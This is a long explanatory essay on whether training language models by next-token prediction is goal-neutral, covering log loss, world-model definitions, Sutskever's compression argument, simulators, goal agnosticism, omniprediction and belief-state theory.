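# Whether next-token prediction is a goal-neutral way to learn a world model

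## What next-token prediction is and what it would mean for it to be neutral

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to pieces of text, called tokens. Developers first train it by next-token prediction. They feed it the opening of a real document, compare its probabilities for the next token with the token that follows, and adjust the network so that this token would have received a higher probability. They repeat this across a very large body of text, the corpus. The procedure contains no instruction about which facts in the corpus matter. Some researchers conclude that it favours no particular goal, because a network that has to predict everything has to represent everything. Others hold that the frequencies in the corpus and the rule for scoring predictions still rank the facts by importance, and so act as an unstated goal.

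### Tokens and the log loss

A token is a short string of characters, often a word or part of one. Software called a tokenizer splits text into tokens before the network processes it. OLMo 2 1B, a small model with public training data, uses 100,278 distinct tokens, and Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured an average of 4.79 characters per token on a large collection of web pages. The context of a token is all the text that comes before it.

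The scoring rule is the log loss, also known as cross-entropy. At each position, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits. It is zero for a probability of 1, one bit for 1/2, two bits for 1/4 and about ten bits for 1/1000, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Researchers call the method self-supervised because the correct next token is already in the text, so no person has to label anything.

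*A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks* (2020) uses the context "The food was", after which "delicious", "expensive" and "bland" are all plausible. Suppose, with invented numbers, that only these three words ever follow it, and that a half-trained model has the proportions wrong:

| Next word | How often it follows in the corpus | Model's probability | Log loss when it comes next |
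| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| delicious | 0.50 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| expensive | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 bits |
| bland | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1 bit |

The average loss is 0.50 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.75 bits. A model whose probabilities matched the corpus proportions exactly would have a loss of 1 bit on "delicious" and 2 bits on each of the others, for an average of 1.5 bits. No other set of probabilities gives a lower average, because the three must add up to one, and any reduction in the average from one word would be outweighed by an increase from the others.

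### Entropy, KL divergence and equal counting

The 1.5 bits are the entropy of the text at this point, the uncertainty that remains even for a perfect predictor. The extra 0.25 bits are the KL divergence, the average additional loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The split holds in general. Write p for the true probability of a token and q for the model's. Since log(1/q) = log(1/p) + log(p/q), averaging both sides over the text gives

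expected log loss = entropy of the text + KL divergence between text and model

*Toward a Theory of Tokenization in LLMs* (2024) does the same derivation for whole sequences. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when q equals p everywhere, so training can lower it but cannot change the entropy. *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that, in practice, one cannot tell from the loss on a single word how much of it is entropy and how much is the model's own error.

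A model at the minimum loss reproduces the true probabilities of the corpus in every context. Real training falls short of this, which *A Mathematical Exploration* attributes to imperfect optimisation, finite data and the limits on what a given network can express. Much of the argument about neutrality is about whether the remaining error falls evenly on everything the text describes or mostly on certain kinds of fact.

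Nothing in the formula directs it. For a corpus of N tokens the total loss is

−log q(token 1) − log q(token 2 | token 1) − … − log q(token N | all earlier tokens)

and every term enters with the same weight. The number in a dosage instruction counts exactly as much as the comma after it. By the chain rule of probability, the sum also equals minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole text. A tokenizer that cuts a word in two therefore does not double the word's importance, because the two smaller losses add up to the loss on the word.

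Weighting every token equally still gives unequal weight to the things that tokens are about, because a context that occurs a thousand times contributes a thousand times as many terms as one that occurs once. Training on long passages similarly gives more weight to predictions with long contexts. OLMo 2 1B trained on windows of 4,096 tokens, where only about half a percent of predictions have fewer than 100 characters of context. Scheibner and colleagues compared four models and found that three agreed almost perfectly once the context passed 1,000 characters, whereas the four disagreed a good deal below 100 characters. They connect this to the objective, which sums over thousands of tokens and so puts most of its weight on long contexts. The models seem to compress long texts well but miss some of the short-range regularity of spelling and grammar. Scheibner and colleagues did not test this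 explanation, and the models' different tokenizers could account for part of the disagreement.

### Predicting well and having a world model

The phrase "world model" has several uses, which causes some of the disagreement. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) proposes a definition that experimenters can check. The world is whatever process produced the data, and the network's activations are the numbers it computes between input and output. The network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear one, can compute a simplified description of the world from the activations, and if that description is a simple or humanly understandable function of the world.

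Their standard example is a network that Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Here the world is the reviewers and their feelings, the simplified picture is the sentiment, and the simple function just reads that one unit.

Li and colleagues add conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is *learned* only if an equally simple function could not have read it directly off the input. This condition is strict, because counts of which words occur together already contain a rough linear map of geography and social relations. A world model is *emergent* only if the required output does not already contain it, and *causal* if changing it changes what the network does. The sentiment unit is causal, because the network wrote negative reviews when researchers fixed the unit at zero and positive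 ones when they fixed it at one.

The definition covers the state of the world and leaves the effects of actions for later work. The debate about prediction needs a fuller definition, in which a world model represents both the state and the rules of what the data describe, and the network uses that representation to make its predictions.

On this view, accurate prediction is not enough to show that a system has a world model. Li and colleagues point out that a lookup table of move sequences could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe perfectly, and that it would be unhelpful to credit the table with a model of the game. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) give a less artificial example in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They simulated planets moving around suns under Newton's laws and trained a transformer (the standard architecture for language models) on sequences of positions to predict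 the next one. It did so accurately, even for solar systems absent from its training. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. A network that had been tracking masses, distances and forces should learn this easily. Instead, the transformer predicted the force vectors poorly, and the law of gravity that best fitted its answers was nonsensical and changed with the slice of data. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up, restates the result, notes that it held for training sets as large as 20 billion tokens, and treats the reason as an open question.

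The data may be part of the reason. The simulations left out the gravitational pull between planets, so each path is close to a plain ellipse, and a network can extend an ellipse without computing a force. The choice of test also matters. Vafa and colleagues define a world model as a set of states plus a mapping from inputs to states, and they judge it by how the network generalises from a few new examples. Li and colleagues look for a representation of the world that can be read from the network's activations. A network could pass one test and fail the other. Vafa and colleagues defend their test by arguing that many different representations can often be read from the same activations, and that finding one does not show that the network relies on it.

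### Three meanings of "neutral"

A person who calls next-token prediction neutral may mean that the trained system assigns probabilities without preferring any outcome or trying to bring one about. This claim is about behaviour and could be true of a network with a badly lopsided world model, so the dispute over world models does not depend on it.

In a second sense, next-token prediction is neutral if its objective adds no weights beyond those in the data. This is close to true of the plain log loss, because every term in the sum has the same coefficient. But equal coefficients do not settle how much of a ranking the data already contain, or whether the logarithm, which is itself a choice of penalty, adds another.

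In a third sense, next-token prediction is neutral if the representation it learns serves equally well every later purpose that depends on the world the text describes, whether that means forecasting a planet's position or working out the force on it. Defenders of neutrality need to limit the claim to these purposes because no learner could serve every purpose equally well. Vafa and colleagues appeal to the no-free-lunch theorem, which states, roughly, that no learning algorithm beats another on average if any function whatever could have generated the data. Every algorithm that does well on some tasks after seeing a few examples does badly on others.

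Next-token prediction could be neutral with respect to a model's weights without being neutral with respect to the purposes the model later serves. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) reports an experiment that separates the two. The researchers took pretrained language models of 270 million to 4 billion parameters and trained them further, always by next-token prediction, on sentences about 512 renamed people from the Wikidata database. One version of the text spelled out each step, as in "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera". The other skipped the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera". Both versions also included single-step facts. The researchers then tested the models on relations that the sentences implied but never stated.

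After training on the step-by-step text, the models correctly answered about 1% of the questions on grandparents and about 1% of those on predecessors and successors, which is little better than guessing. After training on the text that skipped the middle person, they correctly answered 73% and 45%. The loss and the family tree were the same in both cases, so the difference in wording changed which facts the models could use to answer later questions. Neither wording taught the models to get from a person's parent to that parent's child, a relation with several right answers when there are siblings.

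The grandparent figure needs some caution because "parent's parent" comes close to stating the answer. When Detkov and Thomson removed such shortcuts in an artificial world with 1,024 states, accuracy fell from 92% to 50%. Training that included every intermediate step failed with or without the shortcuts. The models and bodies of text were also small, so the experiment does not show what happens over a whole corpus, where the same fact appears in many wordings.

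### Why the question matters for natural abstractions

An abstraction is a summary that keeps some information about a thing and drops the rest. In his LessWrong post *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, John Wentworth, an independent researcher in AI alignment, divides his hypothesis about abstractions into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, the information that matters far away fits into a summary much smaller than the system. The second is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of minds will learn approximately the same summaries. His example is a box of bouncing balls. Chaos soon wipes out any trace of where each ball started and how fast it moved, but the total energy, the number of balls and the volume of the box stay the same.

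If the hypothesis is right, engineers could expect to find human concepts inside an AI system and to specify goals in terms of them, which would make alignment much simpler. Wentworth considers the hypothesis an empirical claim that still needs testing. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he describes theorems about which information survives over long distances, and says the mathematics does not yet cover which kinds of agent would converge on that information.

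One objection is that a summary is always good for some purpose, so minds with different goals would keep different information. Pretraining on text can answer this objection only if the training is neutral across purposes. If it is, and the network's summaries match human ones, then no shared goal is needed to explain the match. But if the corpus and the loss favor some purposes over others, a network may have human concepts because people wrote the text, and several networks may agree because they share an objective and much of their data.

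Wentworth expects recognisable structure to come from solutions that are robust to small changes in the data or the parameters, not from good prediction alone. In the interview he notes that an optimal system could in principle encrypt everything on the way in and decrypt it on the way out, with noise in between. The belief state, the internal summary an ideal predictor needs, is the subject of a separate mathematical question.

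### Pretraining and what comes after it

The models people use in 2026 have been trained with more than next-token prediction. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) describes the usual order as pretraining on internet-scale text, then fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, developers train the model on examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, they reward outputs that succeed at a task or please a judge. These last two stages have openly stated goals, and the claims about neutrality concern only pretraining.

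This limits what we can learn from a finished product. An assistant that reasons well about causes and consequences may have learned to do so in pretraining, or in later training on records of actions and their results, which some developers use for this purpose. Zhu thinks pretraining can give a model implicit knowledge of how the world changes, since the text describes many events and their outcomes, but he warns that it does not guarantee reliable predictions about unfamiliar interventions or over long interactions. Tests on models that have had only pretraining, or on small networks whose entire training the experimenters control, therefore give more direct evidence of what next-token prediction teaches.

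## The view that predicting text requires modelling the world behind it

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, has argued in several interviews that a network learns about the world by learning to predict text. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that a network can predict the next token well only if it understands the "underlying reality" behind the text. He granted that the network learns statistics, but argued that it cannot compress the statistics of human writing very far without working out what produces them. People write as they do because of their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a network that predicts their writing well enough should be able to deduce those too.

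A program that predicts text can also be used to compress it. If the predictor gives a token probability q, a coding program can store that token in about −log q bits, so the total log loss on a text is roughly the length of the compressed file. In *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), a transcript of his talk with NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang, Sutskever traces OpenAI's early interest in prediction to this link. He said that compressing data really well requires extracting the secrets hidden in it, and he took the sentiment unit in the Amazon review network as an early confirmation. He called text "a projection of the world" and said that the more accurately a network predicts, the more "resolution" it gets on people, their motives and their situations. The talk took place the day after GPT-4's release, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023), and Sutskever thought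 better next-word prediction was perhaps the most important difference between GPT-4 and ChatGPT.

In a later interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he put the neutral view simply by comparing pretraining with reinforcement learning. Developers who use reinforcement learning have to decide which tasks to train on, but with pretraining nobody had to decide, because the answer was "everything".

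### The detective novel

In *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, a conversation with Greenberg (2022), Sutskever gives his standard example, the last page of a mystery novel. The detective is about to announce who committed the crime, and the next word is the name. To predict that word well, a network would need to have followed the novel closely.

When a detective story is about to name the killer, grammar shows only that a name comes next. To choose among the names, the predictor needs a list of the characters, excluding the victim and probably the detective. It also has to track where each remaining character was, who could get at the weapon, who had a motive, and who knew something that only the killer could know. Because characters can lie, it has to keep their claims separate from the facts. If the nephew claims that he spent the evening in the wet garden, the predictor has to connect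 that claim with a mention forty pages later that his shoes were dry.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are eight suspects.

| State of the predictor | Probability on the culprit's name | Log loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows only the list of suspects | 1/8 | 3 bits |
| Has narrowed the list to three | 1/3 | 1.6 bits |
| Has narrowed the list to two | 1/2 | 1 bit |
| Has solved the case and is 95% sure | 0.95 | 0.07 bits |
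| Has fallen for a false clue, with 93% on an innocent suspect and 1% on each of the others | 0.01 | 6.6 bits |

Solving the case saves just under three bits. Averaged over many such novels, the most any predictor can save at this word is the mutual information between the clues and the culprit, which is how much the clues reduce uncertainty about the name. With eight equally likely suspects, this is at most three bits. A predictor that misreads the clues can do worse than one that ignores them.

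Working out how the murder was done helps a predictor with more than the murderer's name. The detective's explanation, which follows the name, also becomes easier to predict. The earlier chapters become slightly easier too, because a slip of the tongue is less surprising from someone the predictor already suspects.

The murder in a detective novel never took place. The name on the last page comes from the plan of a novelist who is trying to mislead the reader. A predictor that has learned the habits of the genre, such as the tendency of the obvious suspect to be innocent, can guess the name somewhat better without following the plot. Sutskever himself called the detective-novel example "an intuitive argument". He added that understanding is a nebulous concept, whereas anyone can measure how well a network guesses the next word. That makes prediction a convenient training objective, but the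 score alone doesn't show how the network made its guesses.

### Simulators and the agents they simulate

The pseudonymous writer janus generalised the view in the 2022 essay *Simulators*, which describes the objective of next-token prediction as ideal conditional inference over the training distribution. Given the opening of a document, the model should work out how probable each continuation is, assuming the document came from the same source as the training data. Anyone can then run the model forward by drawing a token from its probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating.

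janus compares the trained model to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a falling rock and a person planning a robbery, and they do not share the robber's aims. In the same way, the model is the rule by which a text unfolds, and the characters in the text are things that unfold under the rule. janus concludes that a model whose objective is prediction can simulate agents with any goals at all, pursuing them with any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own power.

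Part of the argument rests on how pretraining works. The model assigns probabilities to existing text, and developers never feed its own output back to it as the next thing to predict, so it gains nothing by steering the text towards something easier to predict. Much of the corpus also doesn't record an agent pursuing a goal. Predicting the year in a timestamp, for example, requires more knowledge of the world but no knowledge of anyone's plans.

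janus makes the larger claims conditional on the loss continuing to fall, and gives two reasons why it might stop too early. Some predictions may be too difficult for even a much larger network to learn, or the documents may not contain enough information to improve them. What janus says about goals would hold even for a model that simulated lawyers superbly and plumbers hopelessly.

### Why predicting can be harder than writing

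Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a network trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting text can be much harder than writing it.

His clearest example is a web page where each line lists the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them and writes "8633, 89, 97". The predictor sees 8633 and has to find 89, which is easy with numbers this small. If the primes have 300 digits, the writer still only has to multiply them, but the predictor has to factor a 600-digit number, which no known method can do in a practical amount of time on an ordinary computer. Failing to factor it adds nearly a thousand bits of loss on that line, far more than failing to predict the culprit's name.

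*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* also gives more ordinary examples. Scientists write the results section of a paper after observing the experiment, but a network has to predict that section without observing it. Predicting a writer's mistakes requires modelling the writer well enough to foresee which ones they will make. People also spend hours or days polishing text that the network must predict with a fixed amount of computation per token. Yudkowsky agrees with Sutskever that learning to predict text means learning to predict "the causal processes of which the text is a shadow", and he infers that a network trained this way would probably not think the way humans do.

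Sutskever had his own reason to reject the claim that predicting human text limits a model to human ability. He told Patel that a network that has learned how people's characters lead to their behaviour could extrapolate, "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree", to a person wiser than any who exists.

Readers replied to Yudkowsky that his examples describe the training task, but his conclusion is about the trained system. The lowest possible loss on a task is a poor guide to the loss that a particular network will reach. One defender of the post read it more narrowly, as showing that the objective keeps rewarding improvement after the network has passed human level. The examples support that narrower claim well. The prime number example also shows that a trained network can fall far short of the best possible performance on its objective, since Yudkowsky himself says that GPT obviously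 won't predict the factors of large numbers, even though doing so would lower its loss.

### Likelihood, weights and preferences

The most exact case for neutrality comes from LawZero, where Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues are trying to build an AI without goals of its own. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) calls a system goal-directed if it breaks a symmetry by preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning. A classifier trained with log likelihood (log loss with its sign reversed) is not, because its objective follows naturally from making observations. A classifier that gives one class double weight is goal-directed, because the extra weight amounts to a preference.

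The algebra shows what the doubled weight does. Let p be the true probability that an item belongs to class A, q the classifier's probability, and w the weight on class A. The average loss is

−w p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q)

and it is lowest at

q = w p / (w p + 1 − p)

With w = 1 this gives q = p, so the best classifier outputs the true probability. With w = 2, it outputs 2/3 for an item that is equally likely to be in either class, and about 18% for an item with a 10% chance of being in class A. Because someone chose w = 2, its output for class A is too high whenever the true probability is strictly between 0 and 1.

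Fornasiere and colleagues extend the point to language. They write that a model trained to match the distribution of human text is not goal-directed as a predictive model, but they add the qualifier "relative to its training corpus". Much of the dispute is about that qualifier. Suppose that a developer leaves the weight at 1 and instead duplicates every class A item in the training set. The loss is the same function of q as before, and the classifier again outputs 2/3 for the even case. The same classifier can therefore be described as having a preference, because it could have been produced by a weight of 2, or as matching the frequencies in its data. So the claim that likelihood adds no preference is correct, but it takes the corpus as given. It leaves open whether the corpus already contains the equivalent of a weight of 2, or of 2,000.

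Fornasiere and colleagues do not consider ordinary text a neutral record of the world. People write to persuade, entertain and coordinate, so the corpus contains what they chose to say about the world. If the internet filled up with pages claiming that the Earth is flat, a model trained on it would produce the same claim. LawZero's remedy is to rewrite the training data to give the source of each claim, which is also a decision about what goes into the corpus.

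The pseudonymous writer porby sets out a related idea, "goal agnosticism", in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* A system is goal agnostic if it has no unconditional preferences about the state of the world outside it, and if a random sample of its behaviour has a negligible chance of being a dangerous optimiser. porby thinks the best candidates are models trained to predict text over a broad distribution. Goal agnosticism concerns what a system prefers, not what it represents. For example, InertBot, a program that does nothing, is goal agnostic in what porby calls an uninteresting way, but it has no model of anything. porby also thinks strong predictors have an incentive to model nearly everything the training data imply, but this is a separate claim and needs the same support as Sutskever's.

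### From the perfect predictor to the trained one

The argument can be written as an identity. Let x be the text so far, y the next token and s some fact about the world, such as who committed the murder. Then

P(y | x) = Σ P(s | x) · P(y | s, x)

where the sum runs over all the possibilities for s. On the right-hand side, a predictor infers the state of affairs from the text and then works out what someone would write if it were so. This is Sutskever's attentive reader. A perfect predictor has to get the left-hand side right for every x, and if s makes a difference there, its probabilities must behave as though it had done the inference.

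Trained models are never perfect, and the average loss can hide what they have failed to learn. Take a mystery novel of 100,000 tokens and a very good model whose loss is a tenth of a bit per token above the entropy. Its excess loss over the whole book is 10,000 bits, and having no idea which of eight suspects is guilty accounts for only three of them. The model could cut its excess loss to a quarter without ever learning to identify the murderer. Sutskever's claim that better prediction brings more resolution can still hold as a trend, but a falling loss doesn't show which facts the network learns along the way. Sutskever has become more guarded himself. He told Patel that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people", and that when one makes a mistake it is hard to tell whether the pretraining data offered too little support on that point. Those models have also had reinforcement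 learning, so the remark isn't clean evidence about pretraining.

A network needs enough parameters and computation to carry out the inference on the right-hand side of the identity, and it lacks these in the case of the large primes. But a network could also compute the left-hand side without that inference. With enough capacity it could store answers, like the tic-tac-toe table, or it could use a shortcut that happens to work, as the transformer trained on planetary orbits seems to have done. Sutskever's compression argument depends on the network being large enough to represent the causes of the text but too small to memorise their effects. Real networks probably meet this condition for some subjects and not for others.

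There is evidence that the pressure to predict text leads trained models to represent things the text doesn't state. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that human brains also learn by predicting their next sensation, and that the best way to predict what a tiger will do is to know about tigers. It cites a study by Anthropic researchers of how the company's model Claude predicts line breaks. They found that the network tracks how many characters it has used on the current line, as a position on a coiled curve in six dimensions, and compares this with the expected line length. No token states the count, and the network learned to track it because doing so lowers the loss. Line breaks are a favourable case, though, because they are common in ordinary documents and the count bears directly on the next token, whereas a culprit's identity matters mainly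 in one novel.

The remaining premise is that the text depends on the fact. New Savanna's *How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024) objects that Sutskever conflates the thoughts of the people who write with the world those thoughts are about. It argues that the reality is not in the tokens, so a model can at best approximate human concepts. This objection seems too strong. People's words depend on their thoughts, and their thoughts depend partly on the world, so when thousands of sailors record the tides, a model can predict their logbooks better by representing the tides. But the objection is right that the world affects text through what people think. To predict a forum for believers in a flat Earth, a model needs to represent what they believe, and the true shape of the planet helps only where it affects what they write.

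*A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) models a conversation as a meaning that arises in a shared context and an utterance that the speaker chooses in light of both. The speaker also often leaves out what the context already makes clear, and the listener can still recover the meaning because they share that context. Two people standing in the rain have little reason to mention it, and if the rain changes none of their words, a model can predict the transcript as well as possible without representing the weather.

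## What the log loss guarantees and under what conditions

Training on text can't teach a model about facts that don't affect the text, such as rain that changes nobody's words. For facts that do affect the text, the log loss comes with mathematical guarantees, which are very strong for a model that has reached the lowest possible loss and much weaker for one that has only come close.

### Why only the true probabilities minimise the log loss

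A loss is proper if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities can do no better, on average, than to report them. It is strictly proper if every other report does worse. The log loss is strictly proper because the KL divergence, its excess over the entropy of the text, is zero only when the model's probabilities q equal the true ones p. The proof uses the inequality log z ≤ z − 1, whose two sides are equal only at z = 1. Putting z = q/p gives

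KL = −Σ p log(q/p) ≥ −Σ p (q/p − 1) = Σ p − Σ q ≥ 0

where the sums run over the tokens that can occur. Equality holds only if q/p is 1 for every one of them.

Squared error is also strictly proper, but absolute error is not. If the chance of rain is 70%, reporting a probability of t gives an expected absolute error of 0.7(1 − t) + 0.3t, which keeps falling until t reaches 1. Training on absolute error would therefore teach a model which outcome is more likely, but not the 70% probability. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with a quantity that is 0 with probability 0.4 and otherwise uniformly distributed between 0.8 and 1. The best guess is the mean, 0.54, under squared error and the median, 0.83, under absolute error, and neither number can be calculated from the other. (The paper prints 0.45 for the mean, which looks like a slip.)

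The true probabilities have no such limitation. Suppose someone must choose an action a whose payoff u(a, y) depends on an outcome y. The expected payoff is Σ p(y) u(a, y), so someone who knows the payoffs needs only p to choose. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, letting a possibly infected person go for a stroll is less risky than letting them work in a nursing home, so the two decisions need different cut-offs, but both can start from the same probability of infection. Someone could also use that probability for a decision nobody had thought of when the forecast was made.

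The payoff must depend on the outcome the model predicts, which for a language model is the upcoming text. With that restriction, a model that reaches the minimum of the log loss in every context serves all purposes equally well.

### What a small error can cost

Now let the model be slightly wrong. Write U_p(a) for the expected payoff of action a under the true probabilities in some context and U_q(a) for its expected payoff under the model's, with all payoffs between 0 and 1. Let a* be the best action under p and b the best action under q. Someone who trusts the model chooses b and loses

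U_p(a*) − U_p(b) = [U_p(a*) − U_q(a*)] + [U_q(a*) − U_q(b)] + [U_q(b) − U_p(b)]

The middle bracket is never positive, because b is the best action under q. The other two each compare the payoff of a single action under p and q. With payoffs between 0 and 1, each is at most half the sum of |p − q| over all outcomes, a quantity called the total variation distance. Pinsker's inequality limits that distance to √(KL/2), with the KL divergence in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Adding the two brackets gives

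loss from trusting the model ≤ √(2 · KL)

For a whole corpus, the average loss is at most the square root of twice the average KL divergence, because an average of square roots never exceeds the square root of the average. An average KL divergence of 0.001 nats therefore means the average loss is at most √0.002, or about 0.045.

A bet shows that this bound can't be improved in general. Suppose a coin lands heads 52.24% of the time and the model gives heads a probability just under 50%. The KL divergence is 0.001 nats. Anyone who bets on the side the model rates more likely will bet on tails and win 47.76% of the time instead of 52.24%, which lowers the probability of winning by 0.045.

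The same average guarantees much less in rare contexts. Suppose passages about one rare disease make up one ten-thousandth of the corpus. If the model is perfect everywhere else, an overall average of 0.001 nats allows a KL divergence of 0.001 ÷ 0.0001 = 10 nats in those passages. A model has this error if it gives a probability of 1 in 22,000 to a word that is certain to come next. The bound there is √20, or about 4.5, which is useless because the loss from a decision can't exceed 1.

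More generally, for a kind of context with frequency f, the bound is √(2 × 0.001/f). It reaches 1 at f = 0.002, so it gives no information about any kind of context that makes up less than 0.2% of the corpus. The imaginary reader of detective novels in the previous section has an excess loss of 0.1 bits per token, so its average loss on decisions could be as high as 0.37. For that reader, the bound gives no information about any kind of context that makes up less than about 14% of the corpus.

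These are worst cases. The errors could be spread evenly, and how a network of limited capacity does spread them is a separate question.

### Omnipredictors

Learning the true probabilities usually takes an infeasible amount of data, so Gopalan and colleagues (2021) proposed a weaker goal, called an omnipredictor. It is defined relative to a class of losses and a comparison class, which is a set of rules for choosing actions. An omnipredictor is a single forecaster whose probabilities work for every loss in the first class. For each loss, a user who acts as if the probabilities were true has an average loss at most slightly higher than that of the best rule in the comparison class. The user can pick the loss after training, without going back to the data.

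Minimising one loss over a limited set of models does not generally produce an omnipredictor. Gopalan and colleagues give an example where the true probability of a positive outcome is x₁/(x₁ + x₂). The best straight line for separating positives from negatives changes direction with the relative weight given to false alarms and misses, so rescaling the output of a classifier trained for one weighting cannot make it the best classifier for another.

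An omnipredictor also needs probabilities that are accurate in detail, and how much detail depends on the rules it is compared with. A model is calibrated if 40% of the cases to which it gives a 40% probability turn out positive, and likewise for every other probability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of all patients come from a clinic where 10% are infected and half from one where 70% are, and that a model gives everyone 40%. The model is calibrated, and acting on it is as good as any rule that treats all patients alike, whatever the loss. But if it is used to guess whether each patient is infected, the guess will always be "healthy" and will be right 60% of the time, while a rule that takes the clinic into account is right 80% of the time. The model is therefore an omnipredictor compared with rules that ignore the clinic, but not when the comparison class includes the rule that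 uses it.

Multicalibration excludes such failures by requiring that, among cases with the same forecast, no rule in the comparison class is noticeably correlated with the outcome. In the example, the clinic is strongly correlated with infection among the patients given 40%, so the model isn't multicalibrated. Gopalan and colleagues proved that a multicalibrated forecaster is an omnipredictor for all convex losses that don't change too abruptly. They also showed that the guarantee can fail for non-convex losses, or when the comparison class includes rules that apply a cut-off to one of the original rules.

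*Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (Gopalan, Hu and colleagues, 2023), a later paper, bears more directly on the log loss. It divides the requirement into calibration and multiaccuracy. Multiaccuracy means that the forecast errors, taken over all cases together, are uncorrelated with each rule in a chosen set. The paper shows that the best logistic regression, which minimises the log loss over weighted sums of these rules, is multiaccurate if training also includes a standard penalty on large weights. Calibration has to be added separately, so even in this simple setting, minimising the log loss meets only part of the requirement.

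*Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim, 2025) replaces full calibration with a weaker condition and needs nearly as little data as learning for a single loss. To come within ε of the best rule, the 2023 method needed an amount of data that grew as 1/ε¹⁰, compared with 1/ε² for a single loss. For ε = 0.1, that is ten billion versus a hundred, ignoring constants.

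*Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (Liu, Luo and Ratliff, 2026) studies forecasts made one at a time against arbitrary sequences of outcomes. It proves that no forecaster can compete on every bounded proper loss at once, even with a comparison class of just two simple rules. For any forecaster, there is a sequence of T outcomes and a loss on which it trails the better rule by at least T/12. This happens because a proper loss can jump at any threshold, including exactly where the forecasts were slightly wrong. For "mixable" losses, which include the log loss and squared error, a forecaster can keep the shortfall to roughly T^(1/3), which becomes negligible per round as T grows.

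This theory concerns forecasters of labels, and the 2025 and 2026 results cover only binary outcomes, whereas a language model chooses among some 100,000 tokens. Pretraining also has no step that enforces multicalibration. A pretrained model might still be an omnipredictor relative to some useful set of rules, but its average log loss alone can't establish that.

### From the next token to the whole future

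An exact next-token predictor is also an exact predictor of everything that follows. By the chain rule,

P(y₁, y₂, …, y_k | x) = P(y₁ | x) · P(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · P(y_k | x, y₁, …, y_{k−1})

Every factor on the right is a next-token probability in some context. A model that predicts these probabilities correctly in every context that can occur therefore gives the correct probability to every possible continuation.

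Small errors in the model add up, because the KL divergence over k tokens is the sum of the average KL divergences at each step. At 0.001 nats per token, the total reaches half a nat after 500 tokens, roughly a page. The decision bound is then 1 for decisions that depend on the whole page, so it gives no guarantee.

A belief state is a summary of the past that is sufficient to predict the whole future. *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) defines it as a vector from which some procedure can sample complete continuations with the right probabilities. The full text so far is a belief state, but it usually includes details that prediction doesn't need. Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001), in *Computational Mechanics*, group together all pasts that imply the same distribution over futures. They prove that no other summary predicts better for futures of any length, and that the current group and the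 next symbol always determine the next group, so the summary can be updated without rereading the past.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. A machine emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. Someone starts watching at an unknown point in the cycle and sees two tokens.

| Tokens seen | What the machine will emit next | Chance that the next token is 0 | If it is 0, the token after it |
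| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 1 | The random bit | 1/2 | 0 for certain |
| 1, 0 | The fixed 0 or the fixed 1, equally likely | 1/2 | 1 for certain |

The two histories give the same next-token probabilities but different belief states. A network that merged them would have no extra loss on the next token, but one step later it could not predict whether 0 or 1 was coming. So training on the next token alone can push a network to keep information about the distant future.

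Where the network has to keep this information depends on its architecture. A recurrent neural network (RNN) reads one token at a time and carries forward only a vector of fixed size. Shai and colleagues point out, based on the earlier theory, that this vector must be a belief state if the RNN predicts optimally. A transformer can look back at all the earlier tokens at every step, so it could use the same final vector for "0, 1" and "1, 0" and reread the tokens when the difference starts to matter.

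*The Belief State Transformer* proves that, for some text distributions, an exact next-token predictor can compute its output from a vector that isn't a belief state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, add a second training objective, which is for the network to predict its own next final vector from the current one and the next token. They prove that if the network meets both objectives exactly, its final vector must be a belief state.

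### Long-range structure without an exact model

*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) proves a guarantee for models that are not exact. A test reads the opening of a real document and a k-token continuation, then outputs 0 or 1. It might check whether a step of arithmetic is correct, for example. The test's advantage is the difference between its average output on the model's continuations and its average output on the real ones, over openings from the corpus. If no test of a given size has an advantage above ε, the model's text is indistinguishable from real text, up to ε, for tests of that size.

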